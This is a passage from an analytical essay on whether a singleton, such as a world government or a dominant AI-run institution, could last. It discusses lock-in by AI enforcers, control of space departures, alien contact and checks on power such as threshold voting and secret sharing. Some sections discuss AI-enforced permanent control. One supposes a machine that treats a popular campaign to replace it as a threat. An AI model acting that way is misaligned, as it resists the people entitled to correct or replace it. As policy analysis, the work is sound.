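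Rulers who only want to stay in power may prefer to forbid all innovation. Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that a totalitarian world government with no rivals to keep up with would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes would threaten it.

However, stagnation would leave the singleton unprepared for new dangers. If a world government had stopped medical research in 1975, it would have had no test or treatment for AIDS when the disease appeared a few years later.

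Suppose a singleton that bans research has a 0.05% yearly risk of collapse from dangers it can't defend against. If it allows research, inventions that could overthrow it raise the yearly risk to 0.1% for the first 200 years, after which better defences cut it to 0.005%. The singleton's chance of surviving 200 years is 90% if it bans research and 82% if it allows it. Over 1,000 years, the chances are 61% and 79%. Allowing research is safer only over periods longer than about 420 years. These invented figures illustrate why rulers who care mainly about their own lifetimes might ban research that would make the singleton safer in the long run.

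Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that people may spend more on safety as they get richer, so slower growth could prolong the most dangerous period. The argument holds only if the spending is effective. If the cost of attack keeps falling faster than the cost of defence, more research may never make the singleton safer.

A singleton may also reject good ideas that nobody else can try. Spain paid for Columbus's voyage after Portugal turned him down, but when China's court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Jared Diamond drew this contrast in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Political unity can't be the whole explanation for stagnation, because Chinese inventors developed movable type and gunpowder weapons while the Song dynasty ruled most of China. A singleton could give its regions separate research budgets,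 but the more freedom they had, the more likely one would be to fund something dangerous.

### Does selection always come back?

Hanson thinks a world government would change what selection favours but would not escape selection. In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), he writes that if a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who gain influence over that government, and that under autocracy it will favour those who win the autocrat's support. He expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will consciously value having more descendants and will treat pleasing the government as one way to get them.

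The levy on fast-growing minds would be an obvious target for lobbying. Any group that won an exemption would regain its full 1% advantage and could spend part of the extra income on keeping the exemption. If lobbying spending rose each year and the list of exemptions kept growing, that would suggest that selection was already favoring such groups.

Hanson sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. A strong government over all of civilisation might manage this, but he thinks it would risk decay and its harms would outweigh its benefits. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), he gives examples of this decay. Large software systems become so tangled that engineers eventually replace them. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. New software and firms can replace old ones, but a world government would be hard to replace.

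These are analogies, and Hanson leaves open whether a world government would behave like a single ageing firm or like a whole industry of competing ones. A singleton could also set up competition, for example between its regions. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to create more diversity, if that served its goals. This would preserve some benefits of competition, though the singleton could still be wrong about which results to reward.

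*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a stronger reply. Selection needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. If the singleton's enforcers are AI systems that supervisors regularly reset to a tested state, selection has very little to act on, however much the population changes. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that some values might stop outcompeting others if AI systems were equally good at practical tasks whatever their final goals. A community that loved music could then use equally capable machines to grow as fast as one that cared only about growth. But it would fall behind whenever it spent money on concerts instead of more machines, so it could keep up only by postponing the concerts.

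This reply works better for a machine government with fixed aims than for a democracy. A democratic singleton has to respond to its voters, and a group that keeps growing faster than the others will eventually outvote them. The singleton could prevent any majority from changing its controls on growth, but it would then be less democratic on one of the most important questions it faces.

Fixed aims can also be the wrong ones. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* considers a world government run by futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters choose measurable goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If such a government's goal were to preserve itself as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might block every rival and let the population shrink comfortably towards extinction.

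Hanson is probably right that selection would act on any gap in a singleton's control, but regular inspections can stop a small gap from growing if the evaders multiply slowly. If they multiply 1% a day faster than everyone else, inspectors have to find 1% of them every day, and a singleton would probably do better to control the computers they run on.

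## Governing across space and meeting other civilisations

Inspectors can catch evaders only in places they can reach in time. A group that leaves Earth could settle where no inspector will arrive for decades, build weapons there and raise descendants who share none of the singleton's aims. Distance weakens a singleton's ability to keep its supremacy and steer its domain, because a colony may become a rival before anyone can stop it, and orders may arrive too late to guide it.

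### How long an order takes

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. This limit is well tested, and better radios can't overcome it. Distances between stars are usually given in light years, the distance light travels in a year.

| Place | One-way signal | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
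| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |

A government on Earth could run the Moon almost like another continent. But an officer on Earth questioning a suspect on Mars might wait 45 minutes for each answer, so the police and judges for Mars would have to live there.

People and weapons travel much more slowly than messages. With present rockets, the trip to Mars takes around seven months, and the planets line up for an efficient launch only once every 26 months. Troops from Earth might therefore arrive almost three years after a revolt on Mars, even though news of it would reach Earth within an hour.

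Governments have coped with slow news before. In 1775, reports of the first battles of the American Revolution took about 40 days to reach London. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2018) calls delays within the solar system trivial and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. The comparison seems too generous, because Rome could get a letter to any of its provinces within a few months. Longer lives might make rulers more patient, but they wouldn't shorten the time rebels have to arm before a response arrives.

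### A revolt 4.25 light years away

Suppose colonists at Proxima Centauri overthrow the singleton's governor. The singleton learns of it 4.25 years later and immediately sends a force at a tenth of the speed of light, more than 150 times as fast as any spacecraft so far. The journey takes 42.5 years, so the force arrives about 47 years after the revolt began. If the colony's economy doubles every five years, it will have grown about 650-fold by then.

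In general, if the colony is *d* light years away, the force travels at a fraction *v* of light speed and the economy doubles every *T* years, the economy grows by a factor of 2^(*d*(1 + 1/*v*)/*T*) before the force arrives.

| Speed of the force | Years from revolt to arrival | Growth, doubling every five years | Growth at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 47 | 650-fold | 4-fold |
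| 50% | 13 | 5.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 99% | 8.5 | 3.3-fold | 1.3-fold |

The speed limit in this calculation comes from physics, but the ship speeds and growth rates are assumptions. At today's growth rates, even the slowest force might win if it started out large enough. At the faster rate, the singleton would have to send an enormous fleet based on news that was already four years old. It could radio newer weapon designs to the fleet on the way, but the crew could build only what their own machines and materials allowed.

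The singleton would do better to station a force at the colony before any revolt. The force would have to stay loyal for decades without supervision, and if it changed sides, the rebels would have an army from the start.

### Would colonies become enemies?

In a 2018 essay for *Nautilus*, which summarises an article in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would become different species, partly through natural selection but mainly by redesigning their own bodies and minds. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too, until some species doubted whether others were conscious. Each would arm itself because it couldn't be sure what its neighbours intended, and the neighbours would see its weapons as a threat.

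On Earth, a government with authority over both sides can stop this kind of spiral. Torres thinks no government could do so between the stars, because its police would arrive far too late. Deterrence might also fail, because a civilisation with a huge number of neighbours might not know which had attacked it, and a powerful enough weapon could leave nobody alive to retaliate.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) inspired Torres's article, also worries about settlement within the solar system. The obstacles he sees to political unity in space include long distances, less mixing between populations and cultural drift, according to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Dark Skies* (2023). Bowen's review of the book for SpaceWatch.Global quotes Deudney's complaint that many visions of life in space "discount the potential for violence and totalitarianism".

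Deudney also worries that a colony able to move asteroids could aim one at Earth. A rock 200 metres across, hitting at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 500 megatons, ten times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. But it would probably take months or years to arrive, so a singleton with good telescopes and its own spacecraft would have a chance to deflect it.

Ćirković rejects most of Torres's argument. He thinks redesigned minds could leave behind our evolved aggression. Attackers would also face long delays and severe supply problems, while defenders could concentrate their forces and destroy anything worth taking. Plunder would make little sense in a galaxy with billions of undefended stars. He adds that people will diverge on Earth too as they redesign themselves, so anyone who considers diversity too dangerous in space would also have reason to suppress it on Earth, a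 conclusion he finds repugnant.

His reply is convincing about wars of conquest but less so about attacks made out of fear, which are central to Torres's argument, because an attacker who only wants to remove a future threat doesn't need to capture or hold anything. His claim about redesigned minds is speculation, as is Torres's claim that they couldn't trust each other.

Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes the risks of interplanetary war and tyranny seriously but thinks institutions could reduce them. He suggests giving the United Nations more responsibility for space or creating a World Space Agency, and eventually moving towards an interplanetary federation. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, also wants governments to start working on rules for colonies, but says there has been almost no progress on governing space in recent decades. A federation might work well within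 the solar system, where members could exchange messages within a day, but between stars a court would have to wait more than eight years for a reply to a question.

### Forbidding departure

A singleton could avoid these problems by letting nobody leave. According to Centauri Dreams' review of Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020), he would prohibit colonising space and exploiting its resources. He would still allow weather and communication satellites, and favours activities that help protect the Earth. Milligan (2024) calls this position "space skepticism". Deudney hopes to achieve it through arms control and closer political unity rather than an ordinary world government, and the restraint he proposes might last for centuries rather than forever.

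*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lists unauthorised space travel as one of the few things a dominant institution might have to prevent. Anyone who got away could build up a separate civilisation until it was strong enough to threaten the institution.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already provides a weak legal basis for controlling departures, because it requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. A singleton could extend this requirement by licensing every launch and inspecting each ship for the means to found a colony.

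Large ships would be hard to hide because they need so much energy. A ship of 1,000 tonnes moving at a tenth of light speed has as much kinetic energy as the whole world now uses in about nine months. A one-kilogram probe at the same speed has only about 126 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $13 million as electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A ban would become much harder to enforce if a probe that small could carry a machine able to build a colony, though such a machine is speculative.

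A singleton might still catch an escaping ship. If rebels left for Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed, a singleton with ships twice as fast could leave up to 21 years later and get there first. It would have to know where they were going and keep its lead in ship design for as long as the ban lasted.

### Settling everything first

A ban on departures would matter much less to an institution that already controlled all accessible resources in space. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that unauthorised travel probably wouldn't threaten such an institution. To gain that control, the institution would send machines that shared its goals to occupy every star system before anyone else could.

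Spreading to other galaxies might take surprisingly little material. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the EA Forum, summarises an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system contains enough matter and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would copy itself on arrival and send a copy to every star there. Known physics seems to allow such probes, but nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

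Occupying the galaxy would still take over 140,000 years with probes travelling at half the speed of light, because the far side of the Milky Way is more than 70,000 light years away. In that time, rebels with faster ships could overtake the probes.

Suppose the singleton launches its probes at 10% of light speed and rebels leave 50 years later at 20%. The rebels will arrive first at every star more than ten light years away, which includes all but a handful of the stars in the galaxy. If the probes had travelled at 99% of light speed, the same 50-year lead would have secured everything within about 5,000 light years, however fast the rebels flew. A singleton that launched before it had fast probes would therefore have to keep forbidding departures from Earth while its slow probes crossed the galaxy.

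### Hanson's race to the frontier

If nobody controls departures, many groups may race to claim the same empty stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how such a race would affect those taking part. In the model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and send out more seeds. The first to arrive at an oasis keeps it. Colonies differ in what they want, and they tend to pass their preferences on to their descendants.

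After enough time, the colonies at the frontier are those whose ancestors spread fastest. If seeds travel a distance *x* at speed *v*, and each colony spends a time *s* growing before it launches its own, then the frontier advances at a speed of

*x*/(*s* + *x*/*v*),

ignoring the time a seed needs to stop. With trips of ten light years at half light speed, colonies that stay 30 years advance at 20% of light speed, and colonies that stay only ten years advance at 33%.

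A colony can't launch seeds immediately, because it needs resources to build them and most die on the way. At the front, colonies launch just enough seeds for an average of one to survive and found the next colony. Hanson finds that colonies would put great effort into making seeds tougher. If only one seed in a trillion survives a trip, doubling the distance a seed can typically penetrate raises its chance of survival to one in a million, and doubling it again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

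A colony that uses resources for comfort, art or a lasting society expands more slowly. Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and moves on. Colonists who fell behind would mostly still try to catch up with the frontier if they kept their ancestors' preferences. Assadi describes a similar future, "Malthusian space colonization", in which agents that want resources for anything besides making more of themselves gradually lose out.

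This result comes from a model that assumes technology has stopped changing, nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, and the race lasts long enough for selection to take effect. Hanson left property rights and other kinds of coordination between colonies for later research.

The number of generations also matters. Colonists who crossed the Milky Way in trips of ten light years would found about 10,000 generations of colonies, while probes sent directly to their destinations might need only one or two. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlement by long trips involves few generations, so it might lead to different strategies from those in Hanson's model.

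To prevent a runaway race among colonies for territory, a singleton would have to stop them from gaining territory merely by arriving first, or stop them from passing on different goals. It could, for example, assign each star system an owner in advance and limit how much of the system settlers may use to launch seeds.

Such rules would be almost impossible to impose later. Suppose the frontier is 100 light years away and moving outwards at 90% of light speed. A radio message would take 1,000 years to catch up with it, and a police ship travelling at 95% of light speed would take 2,000. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. For a singleton, that era would probably end soon after the first fast ships left without its rules.

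### Colonies with the same fixed goals

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that distance is compatible with lock-in. If every expedition carries the same stable goals, each colony can keep pursuing them without hearing from Earth, and error correction can preserve the goals over long periods. Colonies may develop different methods, but they could carry identical rules for settling differences when they meet.

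Such colonies could form one of Bostrom's leaderless singletons, held together by shared values. This would also remove the main cause of the conflicts Torres predicts, because colonies that could trust each other's goals would have much less reason to arm.

However, the scheme makes it harder to lock in a single interpretation of the founders' goals. Finnveden and colleagues prefer a central interpreter for complicated goals, but only as far as communication allows. A colony 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for a ruling, so it would need its own interpreters. If the founders never decided whether digital copies of a person should have votes, one colony might give every copy a vote while its neighbour gave them none, with both believing they were following the same constitution.

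Rules for settling such differences would have to be written carefully. For example, a rule that the earlier ruling wins would have to specify whose clock to use. Relativity implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first, if light couldn't have travelled from one to the other.

Colonies would also need to confirm that their neighbours still had the original goals. They could exchange inspectors, but a colony that had secretly drifted from those goals would try to deceive the inspectors, and it might have gone centuries without a visit. Even if each colony had only a one-in-a-billion chance of drifting dangerously, about 100 out of 100 billion would go rogue. Their neighbours could respond within years rather than millennia, provided the original rules required it and they had enough force to win.

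A singleton could reduce these problems by staying small. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution that only wants to outlive the Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems, with communication delays of a few years. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced civilisations will generally prefer a compact "city-state" to an expanding "empire-state", because delays, limited bandwidth and noise would make a large civilisation less efficient. He points out that stars convert less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, and thinks a civilisation could get at least ten times as much from the gravity of a dead star without expanding.

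His argument may be right about most civilisations without making a singleton safe. If one small group within the city-state wanted to expand, it could claim the stars that everyone else had left alone, so a compact singleton would still have to control departures.

### Separate singletons

A singleton might instead let its colonies become independent. Bostrom allows many singletons to exist at once if they are too far apart to affect each other, but colonies around neighbouring stars could still send weapons against each other, even if they couldn't help or govern each other quickly. The expansion of the universe will never separate these colonies, because gravity holds the Milky Way together.

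Colonies could become safe from each other if defence were overwhelmingly easier than attack. Each might then control its own solar system indefinitely. But none would be supreme over its neighbours, and the original singleton would have given up its supremacy by letting them become independent.

Colonies in very distant galaxies could come closer to true separation, because the expansion of the universe might eventually carry them beyond each other's reach. The original singleton would have to accept that it could never correct a colony that went wrong.

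### Meeting another civilisation

A singleton that controls everyone on Earth may not be stronger than an alien civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* treats aliens as the main exception to its claims about dominant institutions, because they could be at least as powerful as the institution when the two first meet. They might have started developing millions of years earlier, and the singleton would have had no chance to inspect their weapons or limit their growth.

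Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson estimated in 2021 when humanity might meet another civilisation. They studied "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand rapidly, visibly change the regions they occupy and stop new civilisations from arising there. They began with the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so if advanced life requires several unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later than we did.

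"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" suggests that few civilisations arise late because expansionist, or "grabby", civilisations will have filled the available space by then. Its model has three main parameters: how many unlikely steps life requires, how often grabby civilisations appear and how fast they expand. The estimates for these come from the history of life on Earth, the date of our arrival and the absence of visible aliens. The model implies that our descendants could meet grabby aliens in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

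Tristan Cook replicated and extended the model in 2022. *AGI and Lock-in* cites his work for the conclusion that we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions quite favourable to aliens. These estimates come from models that rely largely on a single known case of advanced life. If our early appearance needs no special explanation, much of the argument for the shorter estimate disappears.

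If the average wait for contact with aliens were a billion years and the yearly chance were constant, contact would add a risk of one in a billion a year. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a singleton must keep its total yearly risk to about seven in ten million, and contact would make up only about a seven-hundredth of that.

Aliens matter much more to a singleton that hopes to last for billions of years. If it never left its solar system, it might eventually face a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies. Ćirković makes a similar objection to giving up space colonisation, because it would leave the universe to any species that did colonise it. But this is a weak argument against waiting. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so a delay of 1,000 years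 would lose about one part in five million.

The outcome of first contact would depend heavily on whether attack or defence was easier. If no civilisation could threaten territory that another already occupied, each could keep what it had. The singleton would still control its own territory, but it would no longer be supreme over everyone within reach. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem of uncontrolled competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

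Attack might also be easy. A one-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of light speed would carry about 28,000 megatons of energy, several times as much as today's nuclear weapons combined. If someone launched it from 4.25 light years away, it would arrive less than six months after the light from the launch. These figures follow from known physics, but whether anyone could accelerate such a projectile and hit a planet with it is speculation.

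A civilisation spread over many stars could survive such a strike and retaliate, while one confined to a single planet might not. A singleton that expected to meet aliens would therefore have reason to spread out, even though that would make its domain harder to govern.

### When galaxies become isolated

The expansion of the universe may eventually remove the threat from outside. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's 2021 prediction of an "Era of Isolation" about 150 billion years from now, when space will have expanded so much that a ship could reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled such a group of galaxies when the era began would never face outside interference again.

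The prediction comes from the standard model of cosmology, which assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. In 2025, results from the DESI galaxy survey hinted that dark energy may be weakening. If so, isolation could come later or not at all. Even if Ord is right, a singleton formed today would have to last about 11 times the present age of the universe before isolation ended any threat from aliens.

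## Correcting its own mistakes and limiting its own power

A singleton that never met another civilisation would still make mistakes, and nobody outside it could correct them. Its own citizens would need a procedure for overruling its leaders, such as elections or courts. But any procedure strong enough to remove bad leaders could also remove good ones, or give power to people who then abolish the procedure.

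This happened in Germany in 1933. The Weimar constitution allowed a two-thirds majority in parliament to change it. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own.

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution could probably prevent revolution and still let its population change the system by voting. Its machines would stop an armed uprising but obey a newly elected government. This works only while elections stay honest. East Germans had no honest elections in early 1989, but they could still hold mass protests. Under a singleton that had made revolt hopeless, people who lost honest elections would have no other way to change the system. If each decade brought a 1% chance that some group would permanently end honest elections, the chance of still having them after 1,000 years would be only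 37%.

### One government and one point of failure

Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, since there are no rivals, refuges or foreign models to limit the damage. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that global governance creates a single point of failure. He thinks this raises the risk of a totalitarian regime that nobody can dislodge, and of what he calls global suicide. He expects that politicians facing less outside competition will put more effort into fighting over existing wealth and find it easier to suppress dissent.

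In another post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines someone whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government able to end civilisation would similarly have to go through every change of leaders and ideas without choosing to do so.

Several readers disputed the comparison. One pointed out that a new political mood has to last for years before it produces a majority in a legislature. Another thought the most likely cause of mass suicide was war between states, which a world government would end. Nobody knows the yearly risk for a government, but a third reader supposed it was the same as an individual's yearly suicide risk, about 13 in 100,000. A world government would then have a 99% chance of surviving a century but only a 26% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

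Whether one government is more dangerous than many depends on how far a government's mistakes spread. Suppose 200 independent governments each have a 1% yearly chance of making a ruinous mistake. If a mistake ruins only the country that makes it, about two countries a year are ruined. A single world government with the same 1% risk would have even odds of ruining everyone within 69 years. But if any one mistake could ruin the whole world, as the release of an engineered pathogen might, the chance of disaster in the first year would be 87% with 200 governments and 1% with a world government.

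Governments don't make their mistakes independently. Hanson notes that policies on pandemics, finance and nuclear power are already converging, because officials everywhere belong to the same community and are reluctant to differ from it. Having many countries therefore protects the world less against mistakes than one might expect.

Bostrom's remedy, keeping different kinds of society within the domain, would work only if regions had real power to differ, people were free to move between them, and each region published comparable results. In spring 2020, Sweden kept its primary schools open while most of Europe closed them, so other countries could compare their own policy with Sweden's.

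The central government might not want this competition. In *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin warns that a world government could help its regions form a cartel, as he says many central governments in federations already do. In a 2017 essay for the World Government Research Network, he also objects that a world government must override some of the world's diversity, or there would be no point in having one.

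His second objection is weaker against a singleton that overrides its regions on only a few matters. But internal diversity gives no protection on those matters, because a wrong policy on engineered pathogens, for example, would apply everywhere.

### How little control would be enough?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman guess that a dominant institution might need to control only two or three things. They consider this more speculative than their claim that control is possible at all.

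| What it would control | Why | How the control could widen |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons able to end its dominance | Someone could destroy it or become too strong to coerce | Inspectors need access to any laboratory that might build one |
| Unauthorised departure into space | Emigrants could build a rival civilisation | Every launch needs approval |
| Possibly some ideas | Certain arguments or technologies might destabilise its AI systems | Officials decide what people may read or study |

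They expect the first kind of control to be fairly easy in one respect, because an institution with a huge military lead would notice anyone building a competing army, even without much surveillance. Weapons of mass destruction might require far more surveillance, but they point out that any civilisation would have to deal with those weapons to survive.

They doubt that the institution would need to control ideas. Human dictators censor because their soldiers and officials might change their minds, but reliably aligned machines would not. The institution might still have to control arguments that could change the machines' goals and technologies that could outclass them. For example, if it relied on an older kind of AI because its goals were more stable, it might have to ban anything better, a simple rule that would greatly affect science and industry.

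Bostrom describes a barely noticeable machine singleton that only enforces background conditions such as security. This would be a minimal order of this kind, and it would meet the first part of his definition of a singleton if nobody could assemble the means to overthrow it.

The second part of the definition requires only the ability to control major features such as taxes and borders, so an enforcer could leave these to its regions and still qualify. But if two regions were about to fight over a river and the enforcer could not impose a settlement, it would not be a singleton, however powerful it was. A minimal singleton therefore has to hold large powers in reserve, and its citizens have to rely on rules about when it may use them.

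Such rules often loosen. Singapore's government promised that data from its Covid contact-tracing system would be used only to trace contacts, but in January 2021 it disclosed that police could also obtain the data and had used it in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. In Britain, ministers had defended a surveillance law as a tool against terrorism and serious crime, but a council used it to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area.

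Some international bodies have stayed narrow for a long time. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, still deals with the mail. But it has no police, and its members, unlike a singleton's, can leave if it oversteps, as the United States threatened to do in 2018.

Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, for instance by expanding its own powers. He may be right about a machine that has no career or budget to protect, but its instructions could still lead it to expand its powers. A machine instructed to prevent every threat to its supremacy might treat a popular campaign to replace it as one. Instructing it to enforce a ban on a list of weapons would be safer, though someone would have to keep the list up to date.

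### Designs for restraint

Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security now requires a world government whose parts restrain each other. He calls this kind of order "negarchy". Its members bind one another through shared laws, divided powers and arms control, so that none can dominate the rest. He distinguishes it from anarchy, where nobody has authority, and hierarchy, where some people command and others obey.

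Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* gives Deudney's two main reasons for rejecting a world government built like an ordinary state. First, it would not make people secure, because a tyrannical world state could kill its own citizens with nobody to stop it. Second, it would be unnecessary, because a government with no foreign enemies can do without much of the military machinery that nation states have built.

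Deudney's historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. In 1860 the federal army had about 16,000 soldiers for a country of 31 million people, and the states had their own militias. This arrangement kept the central government from becoming a military despotism, but it also left 11 states able to secede and raise armies. The war that followed killed more than 600,000 people, and the Union was not clearly supreme, as a singleton must be, until it won.

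A singleton could have its legislature, courts and forces check each other without giving its members this kind of independence, as long as no region had the means to defy a decision on which all three agreed.

Elections are the most familiar way to correct a government, but a new singleton would have no history of peacefully handing over power after losing one. Adam Przeworski found in *Acquiring the Habit of Changing Governments Through Elections* (2015) that peaceful handovers become more frequent once a country has had its first. Somin worries, in a piece for the Cato Institute, that a world government would make voters' ignorance of politics more damaging. With billions of voters, each would have almost no effect on the result and therefore little reason to study the issues.

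Dividing power between a centre and its regions gives people another way to resist. But in an essay published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, Somin cites the United States, Canada and Australia to argue that constitutional limits on central governments tend to give way in a crisis. American federal spending has risen from about 3% of output in 1929 to about 23%. Canada fits his argument less well, because its provinces and municipalities now do most of its public spending. Wars drove much of the growth in federal power, but a singleton would have no foreign wars to fight.

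A singleton could also require several people to approve any use of force. This would restrain its leader only if the approvers didn't all answer to that leader. The United States, for example, requires two officers to act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which protects against a rogue officer but not a rogue president, who can order a launch alone.

Cryptography can help enforce such a rule. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to divide a code among nine people so that any six can recover it and any five learn nothing about it. The code is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives another point on the curve. If the curve's equation has degree five, six points determine it, while five are compatible with every possible code. The scheme works only if the armed machines reject orders that lack the code, so engineers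 who could rebuild the machines would also need watching.

Sunset clauses make powers expire unless somebody renews them. Hitler's Enabling Act had a four-year limit, and the Reichstag he controlled renewed it in 1937 and 1939. In 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause forces a debate, but it restrains the government only if those voting on renewal are free to refuse.

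Protecting the rules for changing other rules may matter most. A singleton could leave every policy open to revision but make it very hard to abolish elections, a free press or the amendment procedure. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove the people who proposed it.

A rule that makes the limits on a singleton's power hard to change has to be hard to change itself. Hungary's old constitution required a four-fifths vote in parliament to set the rules for writing a new one, but it let a two-thirds majority amend nearly everything, including that requirement. In 2010 the Fidesz party won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. It used its two-thirds majority to delete the four-fifths rule, and then wrote a new constitution without the opposition's agreement.

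### Six votes out of nine

Suppose a body of nine people controls the singleton's armed forces, and six must vote yes before the forces can act. A plotter tries to bribe or blackmail all nine, with a 10% chance of success for each. In a real emergency, each member has an 80% chance of being reachable, convinced and ready to vote yes in time. If the members are independent, the results are:

| Votes needed | Chance the plotter gets enough votes | Chance of deadlock in an emergency |
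|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six makes capture about 14 times less likely and deadlock about four times as likely. If plots and emergencies are equally common, six votes is the best threshold when a capture would do between about 80 and 2,900 times as much harm as a deadlock. Five is better below that range, and seven is better above it.

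Requiring unanimity has worked badly in the past. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Only one parliament passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763. Stronger neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795.

A plotter may also want to paralyse the body rather than control it. With six votes needed, four captured members are enough to block any action. The chance of capturing at least four is 0.8%, about 130 times the chance of capturing six. Leaving seats empty may be even easier. The World Trade Organization's appeals body had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new cases.

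The calculation also fails if one person chooses all nine members. If the members served nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year, a president with a four-year term could fill only four seats, which is too few to order an attack but just enough to prevent one.

A singleton could reduce the conflict between speed and safety by using two voting thresholds. In a nine-member body, five votes might authorise force for 30 days, and seven might be needed to continue. Members would have time to examine the evidence before the second vote. If each then had a 95% chance of supporting a justified operation, the body would wrongly end it less than 1% of the time. A plotter with five votes could use force for only 30 days, but that might be long enough to arrest the other four members. The temporary authority would therefore have to exclude action against the body itself, and the forces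 would have to refuse orders to take such action.

### Could a limited singleton be too weak to last?

Craig thinks Deudney's order would be too weak for a world with nuclear weapons. If a world government has no monopoly on the weapons needed for war, a nuclear-armed member can ignore its laws. The government must then either give way, which destroys its authority, or fight a nuclear war. Craig also expects illiberal nuclear powers to see Deudney's system as American dominance in disguise and refuse to join, as Stalin refused the Baruch Plan. He cites the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought in 1946 that even a 99% guarantee against cheating was not good enough.

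This argument is stronger on how a limited order could begin than on whether it could survive. The events of 1946 show that states wouldn't disarm without near-certainty that others had done the same, but not that a government with divided powers would fail after everyone had disarmed. Craig's authoritative world state would also be difficult to start, because he accepts that states will reject one that a single member dominates. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, likewise asks how the world could reach Deudney's system without the violence and hierarchy it is supposed to avoid.

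New technology might also make a short list of controls inadequate. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and that people can use almost all of it to do harm. Controlling only the most dangerous inventions has worked so far, he writes, because there are few of them. If there were many, governments might not know in advance what to control. He thinks defence won't solve this, because destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. He ends by asking readers for a better alternative to ending privacy.

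Huemer may be too pessimistic about defence, since vaccines and better ventilation can protect people against pathogens nobody has identified yet. But a singleton designed around today's dangers would probably need new powers eventually. If its constitution made it impossible to gain them, it might collapse or break its own rules.

The Roman Republic let its officials appoint a dictator in an emergency, for no more than six months. For about three centuries, dictators gave up power on time. In 82 BC Sulla, who had captured Rome with his army, became dictator with no time limit, and Julius Caesar later took the office for life. The limit had worked while no dictator commanded soldiers more loyal to him than to the republic.

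Hanson thinks a world government with today's institutions probably wouldn't last long. He writes on Overcoming Bias that existing forms of government seem less competent and less accountable at larger scales. In his view, inventing a much better form of government also makes a lasting bad one more feasible.

### How likely is lasting totalitarianism?

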